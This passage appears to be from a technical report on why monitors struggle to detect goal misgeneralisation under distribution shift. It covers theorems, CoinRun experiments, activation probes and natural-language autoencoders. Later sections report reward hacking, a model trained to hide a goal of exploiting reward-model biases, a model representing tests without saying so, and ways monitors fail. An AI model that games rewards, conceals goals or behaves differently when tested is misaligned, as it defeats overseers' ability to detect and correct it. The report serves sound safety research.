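- **Small input distance:** the two input distributions are close on every set of inputs where two classifiers from the class disagree. This is the narrower distance that replaced total variation distance in the general bound.
- **A good joint classifier:** some classifier in the class has a low error in both settings. If λ is the smallest possible sum of training error and deployment error, then λ is small.

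The second and third assumptions together are enough. The algorithm can simply learn from the labelled examples and ignore the rest. The two theorems show that covariate shift can't replace either of them:

| Assumptions | Is success guaranteed? |
| --- | --- |
| Small input distance and a good joint classifier | Yes |
| Covariate shift and a good joint classifier | No (Theorem 1) |
| Covariate shift and a small input distance | No (Theorem 2) |

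Both negative results have the same form. However small we make λ or the distance, there are a training distribution and a deployment input distribution P′(X) with the following property. For every algorithm and all sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies the two assumptions and yet

Pr[deployment error ≥ 1/2] ≥ 1/2

With two possible answers, tossing a coin gives an error of 1/2. The problem remains however large the samples are. The other two assumptions together suffice without covariate shift. This matters for goal misgeneralisation because most published examples are covariate shifts. An operator can know that the labelling rule has stayed the same without knowing how it labels new inputs.

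### Odd and even houses

The proofs use evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points occur in training and the even-numbered ones in deployment.

We can picture the points as houses on a street, numbered from 1 to 2,000, with odd numbers on one side and even on the other. A delivery robot learns from the odd-numbered houses, where every customer wants parcels left at the front door. In deployment, it serves only the even-numbered houses. The class of classifiers contains rules of the form "front door up to some house number, back door beyond it", including "always front door" and "always back door".

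Two labelling rules fit all the data:

- **Rule F:** every house wants the front door.
- **Rule B:** odd-numbered houses want the front door and even-numbered houses want the back door.

Either rule could have held all along, so the shift is a covariate shift in both cases. The labelled training examples and the unlabelled deployment addresses are also identical. But at each even-numbered house, a delivery that is right under one rule is wrong under the other. For any classifier, therefore,

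error under Rule F + error under Rule B = 1

| Robot's behaviour at even-numbered houses | Error under Rule F | Error under Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always front door | 0 | 1 |
| Always back door | 1 | 0 |
| Front door up to number 500, back door beyond | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss at each house | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |

At least one of the two errors is 1/2 or more, so for any algorithm we can pick the rule under which it fails at least half of the time. This proves Theorem 2. The input distance is tiny because two classifiers from the class disagree only on a continuous stretch of the street. The counts of odd and even numbers in any such stretch differ by at most one, so its shares of the training and deployment inputs differ by at most 1/1,000.

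Theorem 1 requires that a good joint classifier exist under both rules, so suppose that training covers a much longer street. Customers want the front door everywhere except between 97% and 99% of the way along, where they want the back door. Deployment covers only the even-numbered houses in the last 1% of the street, which training left out. If customers there want the front door, "always front door" is wrong in 2% of training cases and never in deployment. If they want the back door, "back door from the 97% mark onwards" is wrong in 1% of training cases and never in deployment. A good joint classifier exists either way, but nobody can tell from the data which of the two it is.

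A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the deployment inputs, but this can increase the deployment error on the same street. The examples given more weight are the odd-numbered houses in the last 1%, and the front door is correct for all of them, so the algorithm chooses the front door for that whole stretch. Without the weights, it would choose the back door there, because that makes fewer errors over the street as a whole. Reweighting therefore cuts the deployment error from 100% to 0 under one rule and raises it from 0 to 100% under the other. Ben-David and colleagues give a similar pair of cases and conclude that nobody can rely on the method without further assumptions.

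### From learning to monitoring

Now suppose that the robot on the first street always uses the front door, and a monitor has to judge whether it is safe. The monitor can be any procedure at all, and may use random numbers. It has the labelled training data, the deployment addresses and a complete copy of the robot. Let a be the probability that it raises an alarm. Because all of this is the same under both rules, a is the same too. Under Rule F, the robot makes no errors and any alarm is false. Under Rule B, the robot is wrong at every house and an alarm is correct. So

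probability of detecting the failure = probability of a false alarm = a

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a total failure 5% of the time. If it declares the robot safe, it is right under Rule F and wrong under Rule B. The reverse is true if it declares the robot unsafe.

The two input distributions in this example don't overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. A monitor that reads exact house numbers would flag the first delivery as unfamiliar. One that tracks only the robot's distance along the street would detect almost no change. The finer monitor is much better at detecting the shift but no better at determining whether the shift is harmful.

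CoinRun has the same structure. The goals "go right" and "get the coin" both fit every training level, and a monitor that detects the coin's new position still can't determine which goal the designers want.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary software operations. A shift in the inputs doesn't reveal which mechanism changed or how the change affects the model's performance. If a model's temperature readings suddenly drop, the weather may have turned cold or a sensor may have broken. The model could be right in the first case and wrong in the second, even if the readings are identical.

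### When accuracy can be known

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating an existing classifier's accuracy in deployment, as a monitor must, is in general just as hard as finding a better classifier. Suppose we know the training distribution P(X, Y) and the deployment input distribution P′(X) perfectly. By Proposition 1, we can work out the deployment accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible labelling rule P′(Y|X) in deployment.

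Anyone who knows the inputs and the labelling rule can calculate the accuracy, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose that two rules remain possible and that the answers are 0 and 1. We can construct a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first rule makes 1 more likely than the second rule does, and answers 1 wherever the first rule makes 1 less likely. On each of these inputs, the classifier is more likely to be wrong under the first rule. Its accuracy therefore depends on which rule is true, and we can't tell from the data which one that is.

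The word "arbitrary" is important, because the accuracy of one particular classifier can be the same under both rules. The spam filter from the section on types of shift, which flags every email with a certain word, is such a case. Its error rate is 20% whether the cause is prior-probability shift or covariate shift, because its two kinds of error happen to balance. A filter that never flags anything would have an error rate of 20% in the first case and 39% in the second. (Garg and colleagues state that in a similar example with two bell curves, the error rates differ for every classifier. That is too strong: if both answers are equally common in training, a cut-off halfway between the curves gives the same error rate in both cases.)

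It follows that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Each relies on some assumption, stated or not. That is also true of average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues propose in the same paper and which a later section describes.

A classifier could try to account for uncertainty by returning a list of plausible answers instead of a single one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works without deployment labels. The list should include each answer in at least, say, 90% of the cases where that answer is correct. The classifier scores how badly each answer fits the input and lists the answers that score below a threshold, which is set separately for each answer.

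Han and colleagues construct two labelling rules that fit the same data but need different thresholds. Under both rules, an answer c is sometimes right for one group of inputs, where it fits well. The second rule, unlike the first, also makes c right for another group, where it appears to fit badly. To be reliable under both rules, a method must include c in its lists of possible answers for the second group, even though those entries are useless under the first rule. Unlimited unlabelled data don't help, because they only show more precisely how common each group is. A method can always be reliable by listing every possible answer, just as a monitor can catch every failure by always raising an alarm.

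Experiments by Han and colleagues show that thresholds from training data can fail badly in practice. A model that recognised human actions from body movements was supposed to include the right answer 90% of the time. On a different collection of recordings, it did so about 50% of the time, and close to 0% for the worst action. Separate thresholds for each action made almost no difference. When another model moved from sketches to photographs, separate thresholds raised the rate for the worst category from 46% to 62%, but lowered the average over the weakest tenth of categories from 87% to 78%. Which of these outcomes would occur could not be predicted from the training thresholds alone. Han and colleagues note that the results are consistent with their theorem but don't prove it.

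Pure concept shift, where the labelling rule changes but the inputs don't, is the extreme case. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) created this shift in ten datasets to test a label-free monitor for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. On nine of the datasets, the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. The monitor's score for separating shifted from normal data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift.

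### How much data an overlap requires

The two-rule argument depends on the training data never including the right answers for even-numbered houses. If the labelling rule stays the same and every deployment input can also occur in training, unlimited labelled data would eventually include the right answer for every deployment input. But real datasets are limited and may omit rare inputs.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, worked out how many examples are necessary even when the overlap is large. Their setting is very generous. The labelling rule doesn't change, and every input is at least half as common in training as in deployment. The right answer is also the same for all deployment inputs, and the algorithm may use this fact, so a single deployment label would solve the whole problem. Without that label, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most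 ε with probability 1 − δ if the total number of labelled and unlabelled examples is below

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

where N is the number of possible inputs, as Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, sets out.

A variant of the street example shows where the square root comes from. In it, training covers all the houses, and the correct answer is the front door for half of them and the back door for the other half. Deployment covers only one of these halves, but the algorithm doesn't know which. The labelled examples give the answers for some houses, and the unlabelled ones identify some houses in the deployment half. The algorithm can learn which half deployment covers only from a house that appears in both samples. As with shared birthdays in a group of people, such an overlap becomes likely when the samples contain about √N houses.

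The number of possible inputs is often enormous. A black-and-white image of just 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the formula requires about 870 trillion examples. The limit also applies to monitors. If a monitor could determine whether "always front door" was right, an algorithm could use the monitor's output to choose between front and back, so the monitor needs about as many examples as the algorithm.

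In practice, similar inputs often have the same right answer, which ought to help. Redko and colleagues describe a second version of the theorem that allows for this. It assumes that the inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that the answer changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. The number of examples must then be at least

√((L + 1)ᵈ · (1 − 2(ε + δ)))

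With L = 3 and the same ε and δ, this is about 810,000 in 20 dimensions and about 10³⁰ in 100. Similarity helps a lot when a few measurements describe each input, but this kind of smoothness alone isn't enough for images or text.

For some settings, Ben-David and Urner also found methods that need hardly more data than the lower bound, and most of the examples can be unlabelled. Unlabelled deployment data are therefore provably useful for domain adaptation in these settings, as long as the other assumptions hold.

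### Activations and outputs

Monitoring the activations of a fixed, deterministic model does not get around these limits. The activations and output are functions of the input X, so any score calculated from them is also a function of the input, T(X).

Under pure concept shift, the distribution of X doesn't change, so the distribution of T(X) doesn't either. Solozobov states this for label-free measures in general, and it holds for activations as much as for confidence scores. On the street with odd and even numbers, the inputs do change, and the activations may change a great deal. But they change in exactly the same way under Rule F and Rule B, so the probability of an alarm is still the same under both. In symbols,

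P(Y | X, activations) = P(Y | X)

Once the input is known, the activations add no information about the right answer, because anyone with the input and a copy of the model could calculate them.

A shift can be harder to detect in a network's activations than in its inputs. If two inputs produce the same activations, a monitor that reads only the activations can't distinguish them, so the total variation distance between old and new activations is never larger than the distance between old and new inputs. Some domain-adaptation methods train a network so that its features look the same in training and deployment, in the hope that a classifier with a low training error will also work in deployment. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a counterexample. The delivery robot provides another. If its network encodes only the position along the street, its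 activations are almost the same on both sides and its training error is 0, but under Rule B it is wrong at every even-numbered house.

Activations and outputs are still useful because they contain information about the model, and an output monitor observes its behaviour directly. If the designers know that customers on the even side want the back door, they can find the fault from a record of where the robot leaves its parcels. Activations can also make a relevant change in the inputs much easier to detect, just as compressing images to class probabilities helped in Rabanser and colleagues' tests.

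There are three cases in which activations or outputs are not simply a function of the inputs that the monitor reads:

- **The model has changed.** After an update, or if someone has tampered with the model, the same inputs can produce different activations and outputs. A monitor can detect this by running old inputs again. It learns that the model is different, but not whether the new behaviour is better or worse.
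- **The model has a hidden memory.** An agent may keep notes from earlier sessions or read documents that the operator doesn't pass on to the monitor. Its activations then depend on more than X. If the heater assistant from the section on unchanged inputs has read about a recall, its activations may reflect this even though the customer's message doesn't mention it. Here, monitoring the activations provides information that monitoring the messages can't. But if we count everything the model has read as part of X, the limit applies again.
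- **The model samples its outputs at random.** A language model can give different answers to the same question. The random numbers have nothing to do with the labelling rule, however, so the distribution of the answers is the same whichever rule is true. Sampling many answers reveals how the model's behaviour varies, and nothing more about what the designers want.

The limit is also weaker for agents whose mistakes affect their later inputs. If the robot leaves parcels at the wrong door, customers may complain, and those complaints become part of its later inputs. The inputs then depend on the right answers, whereas in the theorems they don't. A complaint is in effect a late and unreliable label, much like the penalties the agent received for following its partner in the wrong order.

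### The worst case and real tasks

These theorems are worst-case results. For any algorithm, there is a labelling rule that makes it fail, but real tasks are not chosen to make algorithms fail. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, and they take the theorems as a reason to look for realistic assumptions under which it is guaranteed to succeed.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replaced the worst case with an average. They assume that the training inputs, the deployment inputs and the labelling rule come from a known probability distribution over possible tasks, and that the labelling rule is the same in training and deployment. The best algorithm then gives each deployment input its most probable answer in light of all the data. Its expected error is

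1 − average over deployment inputs of the probability of the most probable answer

Suppose that, on 90% of streets like the robot's, customers on the even side want the same door as those on the odd side. The best choice is the front door, with an expected error of 10%. On any particular street, the error is still either 0 or 100%, and no number of unlabelled addresses is enough to determine which. Dong and colleagues also prove that the remaining uncertainty about the answers sets a lower limit on the error of every algorithm, even with infinite samples. Structure in real tasks can make this uncertainty small, but the monitor then depends on knowledge about similar tasks as well as its data.

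For many ordinary classifiers, that knowledge is quite good. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of X-rays from similar but different machines, where doctors would probably make the same diagnosis for the same patient. It adds that a guarantee also requires the two sets of inputs to overlap, or the labelling rule to have a known mathematical form. (The section on labels and designed tests returns to such guarantees.)

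The objection is weaker for goal misgeneralisation. First, the two competing rules are not contrived. "Go right" and "get the coin" are both simple, and both fit the training data because of an ordinary gap in it. Second, developers usually correct a model when its proxy leads to visible errors in training or testing, so the proxies that survive until deployment are more likely to be ones that the available labels couldn't distinguish from the intended goal. This selection makes cases like those in the theorems more common among deployed models than among tasks in general, though nobody has measured by how much.

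Designers also usually have an idea of what they want, which the theorems leave out. A designer who saw a single level with the coin in the middle could immediately give the right answer. That answer is a deployment label, and the algorithm in Ben-David and Urner's setting lacked only one such label.

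## Monitoring activations

A network calculates its activations from its inputs, so the activations can't show which answers the designers want. But they may make a relevant change in the inputs easier to detect, and they may show how the model arrives at its answers, which is evidence of the goal it pursues.

### Distance between activations

To measure how unfamiliar an input is, the operator runs the model on the reference set and records the activations of one layer, which gives a list of numbers h for each input. The simplest method fits a bell-shaped distribution to these lists, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the numbers vary, separately and together. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the mean, adjusted for this variation (the Mahalanobis distance):

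d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

If the numbers vary independently, d² is the sum of their squared deviations, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. For example, if one activation has a standard deviation of 2 on the reference set, another has 0.1, and both are 1 away from their means on a new input, the first adds 0.25 to d² and the second adds 100. The score is therefore most sensitive to activations that were almost constant on the reference set.

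Monitors that measure how far activations are from those seen in training can miss goal misgeneralisation, because the agent may not encode the feature that changed. In CoinRun, the coin was always the same distance from the end wall during training. If one of the agent's activations encoded that distance, a coin in the middle of a level would produce an enormous anomaly score. But training gives the agent little reason to encode it, because something that never varies doesn't help to predict the reward. An agent that does well by running right can leave the coin out of its activations altogether, in which case no measure of distance between activations will detect that the coin has moved.

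This weakness is probably less serious for large language models, which learn to represent a great many things from general text before anyone trains them for a particular task. (The next section covers the use of activation distances alongside safety classifiers for such models.)

### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether monitors of this kind detect the moved coin. They trained one agent on the usual levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in a random place. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever a monitor raised an alarm, the expert chose the next action. Each experiment used 1,000 random seeds to generate the levels. An expert's time costs more in some applications than in others,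 so they didn't put a price on help. Instead, they varied each monitor's threshold and compared how often the agent reached the coin when the monitors requested help equally often.

Five of the monitors measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action, for example by the probability of its most likely move. Two more used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map normal data close to a single point and scores new data by their distance from that point. One took the raw screen images as input, and the other took the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer.

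All seven monitors did better than an agent that never asked for help. But Trinh and colleagues found that asking at random moments clearly beat all five uncertainty measures and did about as well as the anomaly detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert often takes over before the agent has passed the coin. The agent's uncertainty rose mostly at the right-hand wall, after the mistake, and rarely at the coin. The detector that read activations triggered requests throughout the level, with no discernible connection to the coin.

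Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the agent's uncertainty in its training levels. A threshold that would have flagged 20% of steps in training also flagged close to 20% in deployment, and the same was true at other percentiles. The agent's uncertainty therefore had nearly the same distribution as in training, even though the agent now kept running past the coin, so an operator monitoring that score would have had very little to detect.

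To find out how much better a monitor could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the deployment levels themselves. At each step, these policies decided whether the agent or the expert should act. An operator couldn't normally do this, because it requires rewards from deployment, but it shows what is possible. Both policies far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone. They did so in different ways:

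| The policy read | Asked for help with the coin present | Asked for help with the coin absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen images | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The policy that read images consistently asked for help when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. The policy that read activations tended to ask near ledges, wherever the coin was. This worked well because many coins were on ledges, where an agent without help tends to jump over them.

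Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations don't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since the activations may have contained a faint trace of the coin that the policy didn't use because asking near ledges already worked so well. But the conclusion fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a coin in view made no discernible difference to the critic's reward estimates. It is less certain how far the result extends beyond one game, one training method and one anomaly detector.

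In later work on CoinRun and a maze game, members of the same team again found that sophisticated detectors did badly. This time, they did worse than a very simple rule, which has the agent ask for help after working on a level for a while without solving it. The rule works because it uses a different kind of information, the missing reward. An agent that went for the coin would usually have finished by then, so the missing reward is a crude label, like the complaints about parcels at the wrong door. However, the request comes late. That seems to do little harm in CoinRun, where even requests at the wall improved the results, but in the forest example the trees could be gone before the agent asks.

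### When the activations look the same

A model can fail in deployment even if its activations have the same distribution as in training and it made few errors in training. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly it can fail, using the counterexample mentioned in the previous section.

In training, the input x lies between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 if x is above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. In deployment, x lies between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 if x is below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A single rule is correct in both settings, namely "answer 1 between −1/2 and 3/2". Now suppose that the network's first layer adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the deployment inputs. Both sets then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no monitor can distinguish them by their activations. But in training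 the upper half of that range calls for 1, and in deployment the lower half does. Whatever the rest of the network does,

training error + deployment error = 1

The first layer removes the change in the inputs but creates a change in the labelling rule, so a network that makes no errors in training is wrong about every deployment input. Ben-David and colleagues' general bound still holds for the activations, with a training error of 0, a distance of 0 between the training and deployment distributions, and a difference of 1 between the labelling rules.

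Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any network with two possible answers:

training error + deployment error ≥ ½ · (A − F)²

Here A is the distance between the frequencies of the correct answers in training and deployment, and F is the distance between the activations. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 to 1, and the bound applies when A is at least as large as F. In Case A of the toy example, "go right" is correct in every training level and in 40% of deployment levels, so A is 0.63. If the agent's activations are the same in both settings, F is 0 and the two errors must add up to at least 0.2.

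A more direct argument gives the exact error rate. If the activations have the same distribution as in training, so do the agent's actions, and an agent that always went right in training still always goes right. Going right is correct in only 40% of levels, so the agent must be wrong in the other 60%. An operator who learned from another source that the correct actions had changed this much could treat unchanged activations as proof of failure.

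The bound gives no information when the frequencies of the right answers stay the same. In the example with the two ranges, each answer is right half the time in both settings, so the bound is 0 even though the errors add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues found the predicted pattern in experiments with three collections of digit images that differ in how often each digit appears. They trained networks to recognise the digits in one collection while making the networks' activations on it resemble those on a second. In all four pairings that they plotted, accuracy on the second collection rose for fewer than ten rounds of training and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the first kept rising.

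Most deployed models aren't deliberately trained to hide the shift, but their activations can still fail to reveal it if the model drops information. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows this with a case much like the CoinRun variant with the painted arrow. Each input consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, and the right answer depends only on whether the second is positive. The two numbers always have opposite signs in training and the same sign in deployment, but the distribution of each number on its own doesn't change.

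A network that keeps only the second number is always right, while one that keeps only the first is always right in training and always wrong in deployment. In both networks, the distribution of activations stays the same from training to deployment, so a monitor that reads activations would rate both networks as equally safe. A monitor that reads the original inputs would detect the shift at once, because the new combinations of signs never occurred in training.

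This is a covariate shift in the inputs but a concept shift in the activations. The same thing happened in the toy case when the monitor no longer covered the lamp, but here the model itself discards the information. Johansson and colleagues point out that the labelling rule is guaranteed to stay the same under every possible shift only if the inputs can be recovered from the activations.

The size of a measured distance can also mislead. Johansson and colleagues compare two problems. In the first, every deployment input also occurs in training, though with a different frequency, so enough labelled training data would determine the right answers. In the second, part of the deployment distribution lies outside anything in training, so the labels can't determine the right answers there. Yet the MMD is smaller in the second problem. Johansson and colleagues propose measuring how much of the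 deployment distribution the training data fail to cover, which gives 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second. For a model that relies on a proxy, this measure is more relevant than the MMD, provided that the operator computes it on data that still contain the feature the proxy ignores.

### Probes

Distances between activations poorly predict whether a model is right. Interpreting what the activations represent is more promising, because designers usually know what they want and lack only a way to find out what the model has learned.

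A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a property from a model's activations. Often it is just a weighted sum of them, converted to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. In CoinRun, researchers could train a probe to predict the coin's position. The game program knows where the coin is, so the labels cost nothing, though the researchers would need some screens with the coin in unusual places. If even a flexible probe can't find the coin, the agent is very unlikely to be pursuing it, and the designers can learn this before deployment. If the probe does find the coin, that proves much less, because a network can encode something that has no influence on its actions. The researchers would then have to change the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

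A probe can also detect a kind of misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it instead of doing the task. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying the inside of neural networks, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that it found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect this signal in real time.

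Such a probe compares the model's activations with labelled examples of the fault, so it can detect reward hacking even when it is equally common in training and deployment. Monitors that compare deployment with past data can miss this case, because neither the inputs nor the activations need to shift.

A probe's main weakness is that it needs labelled examples. Suppose developers want a probe that distinguishes a CoinRun agent pursuing the coin from one pursuing the goal of running right. In the training levels, both goals lead to the same moves, so the developers can't label any step by watching the agent. They could build levels in which the goals conflict, but only if they have already thought of the proxy goal. They could also deliberately train other agents to pursue the wrong goal and use them as examples, but then the probe has to work on an agent it wasn't trained on.

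Probes can also learn a proxy. If every reward hack in the probe's training data involves a coding agent editing the tests for its own program, "the agent is editing a test" fits the labels as well as "the agent is exploiting its score" does. A probe that learned the first property would miss an agent that flatters a human judge and would raise false alarms about coding assistants whose task is to write tests. Collecting unlabelled activations can't settle which property the probe has learned, for the same reason that unlabelled inputs couldn't settle which one the model had learned.

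An agent can also learn the wrong goal without any internal sign of wrongdoing. The CoinRun agent had no reason to represent "I am cheating", and running right isn't cheating in any sense a probe could detect. Probes for deception or reward hacking are better suited to models that represent the designers' wishes and act against them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to use individual neurons as detectors without relying on labels. They worked with open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and chose neurons by which texts activate them and what they contribute to the model's output. These neurons generally found harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned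 models. Someone still needs an idea of what to look for to decide which neurons matter.

### Answers reached for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses trusted examples of good behaviour instead of labelled examples of the fault. The operator collects cases where someone has checked that the model behaved correctly, and records which internal processes produced its answers. In deployment, the monitor flags an answer if a different process produced it, even if the input looks ordinary. It should also not flag a strange input if the model handles it through the usual processes.

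The robot claw from the first section is an example of where this could help. Suppose an agent can either grasp the ball or hold its claw in front of the camera so that it only appears to grasp the ball, and human judges rate both highly. If the trusted set contains only real grasps, checked by touch, the monitor should be able to detect the fake ones without any labelled examples of them, because the agent selects them by a different internal route.

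This works only if the agent can produce its behaviour by two different processes and the trusted set contains only the good one. The CoinRun agent has a single process, which makes it run right. In training this takes it to the coin, so its designers would naturally trust those runs. It runs right in deployment for the same reason, so a monitor that looks for unusual reasons would not find any. The same is true of a model that learned to predict an engineer's labels instead of the correct ones, as in Friedl and colleagues' example. Predicting the engineer is the normal process on every trusted case where the two labels match.

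Mechanistic anomaly detection is therefore better suited to catching a model that switches strategy in deployment than one that has followed a proxy all along. To expose such a proxy, the trusted set would have to include inputs on which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions. But if the designers had those inputs and the right answers, they could test the model on them directly.

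### Translating activations into text

A probe can answer only the question for which someone built it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs no question. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a description of them.
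2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

They measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

This is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average and 1 if it is perfect. The tools in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

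Researchers used them, for example, to explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. In the Russian case, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The model had learned a rule that fitted those examples. The questions were ordinary English, so nothing in them would have triggered an input monitor.

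A more demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden goal. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models (programs that score a model's answers in training) supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Another AI model had to find the underlying cause of its behaviour. This investigator could succeed without access to the training data by talking to the model and reading the text descriptions of its activations. In a typical success, it asked for something like a recipe, noticed that it contained chocolate, and found descriptions of the activations that linked this to known biases of reward models.

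This comes close to reading a proxy directly from the activations. The recipe alone shows an odd preference, but the activations connected that preference with pleasing the reward model. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations down into a fixed list of recurring features, revealed the preference for chocolate but not this connection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite earlier work in which a sparse autoencoder helped investigators only if its training data included the invented documents.

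The verbaliser's training texts didn't include those documents, but it began as a copy of the model that had read them, which may explain part of its success. The layer also mattered, since descriptions of activations two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The tool helped investigators find the cause but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they discovered.

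An earlier audit of a model with a hidden objective also suggests that access to a model's internals or training data helps auditors find its goal. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* (2025) reports that the team that could only send the model prompts failed to discover the goal. The researchers later compared eight techniques, and analysis of the training data and of internal features worked best. According to the same summary, a goal implanted through documents is easier to trace than one that emerges from many diffuse influences, as a natural proxy would. On the other hand, the researchers had trained this model to hide its goal, and a model that learned a natural proxy would have no particular reason to hide it.

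Text descriptions can also reveal a hidden condition to which a model responds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them for signs that Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, these signs appeared above the noise level of roughly 5% of cases. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned in its output that it might be in a test. If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, designers would want to monitor whether it thinks so. However, the rates are useful only for comparisons. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model considers a test 20% likely.

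### How reliable the readings are

The descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king the text never mentions. More training didn't make these errors less common. The general theme is usually right, though, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions from several neighbouring points in the text.

A tool can also reconstruct activations well from false descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines the first stage of training, in which the verbaliser learns from another model's guesses about what the activations contain. When the researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements, the resulting tool for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reconstructed the activations almost as well as before, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two halves of the tool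 can evidently learn to pass information through text that misleads a human reader. The method was somewhat robust to milder interference, such as irrelevant statements.

The tool needs no labels for hidden goals, but it still relies to some extent on trusted examples, because its readers depend on sensible starting descriptions and independent checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies against training data, changed prompts and other tools. They also tested whether a description referred to something that influences the model. While Opus 4.6 was composing a couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half of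 the time, which is evidence that the plan existed but also shows that the method is still imprecise.

Tools that answer direct questions about activations have a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that simple rewording of the questions changed the tools' scores by up to 10% in either direction. The tools also sometimes gave confident but made-up explanations. A question such as "Is the model pursuing reward?" can itself suggest the answer. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, may be unable to describe that trigger even if other methods can find it in the activations.

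The verbaliser takes too much compute to run on everything. It writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each set of activations, so describing every point in a 10,000-token text takes about five million tokens. An operator could run a probe that needs little compute on all traffic and use the verbaliser only on the cases the probe flags, but would then get no description of any fault the probe misses.

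Developers are nevertheless relying on activations more, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's interpretability team has accordingly shifted from trying to explain networks completely to building tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey writes that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general, describing many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

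## Monitoring outputs

A wrong goal does harm only through a model's answers and actions, which are easier to interpret than its activations. An operator can track statistics of these outputs, such as how often the model gives each answer and how confident it is, without deciding whether any answer is right. A person or another model can also judge the content of each answer. Statistics are easy to collect, but they may not change when a model competently pursues a proxy. Judging content can expose such a model if the judge knows what the designers want.

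### Estimating how often each answer is right

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for months after deployment the classifier predicts pneumonia at about the same rate. In January its predicted rate jumps to 5%. The operator wants to know how common pneumonia really is now, and whether the classifier is still accurate.

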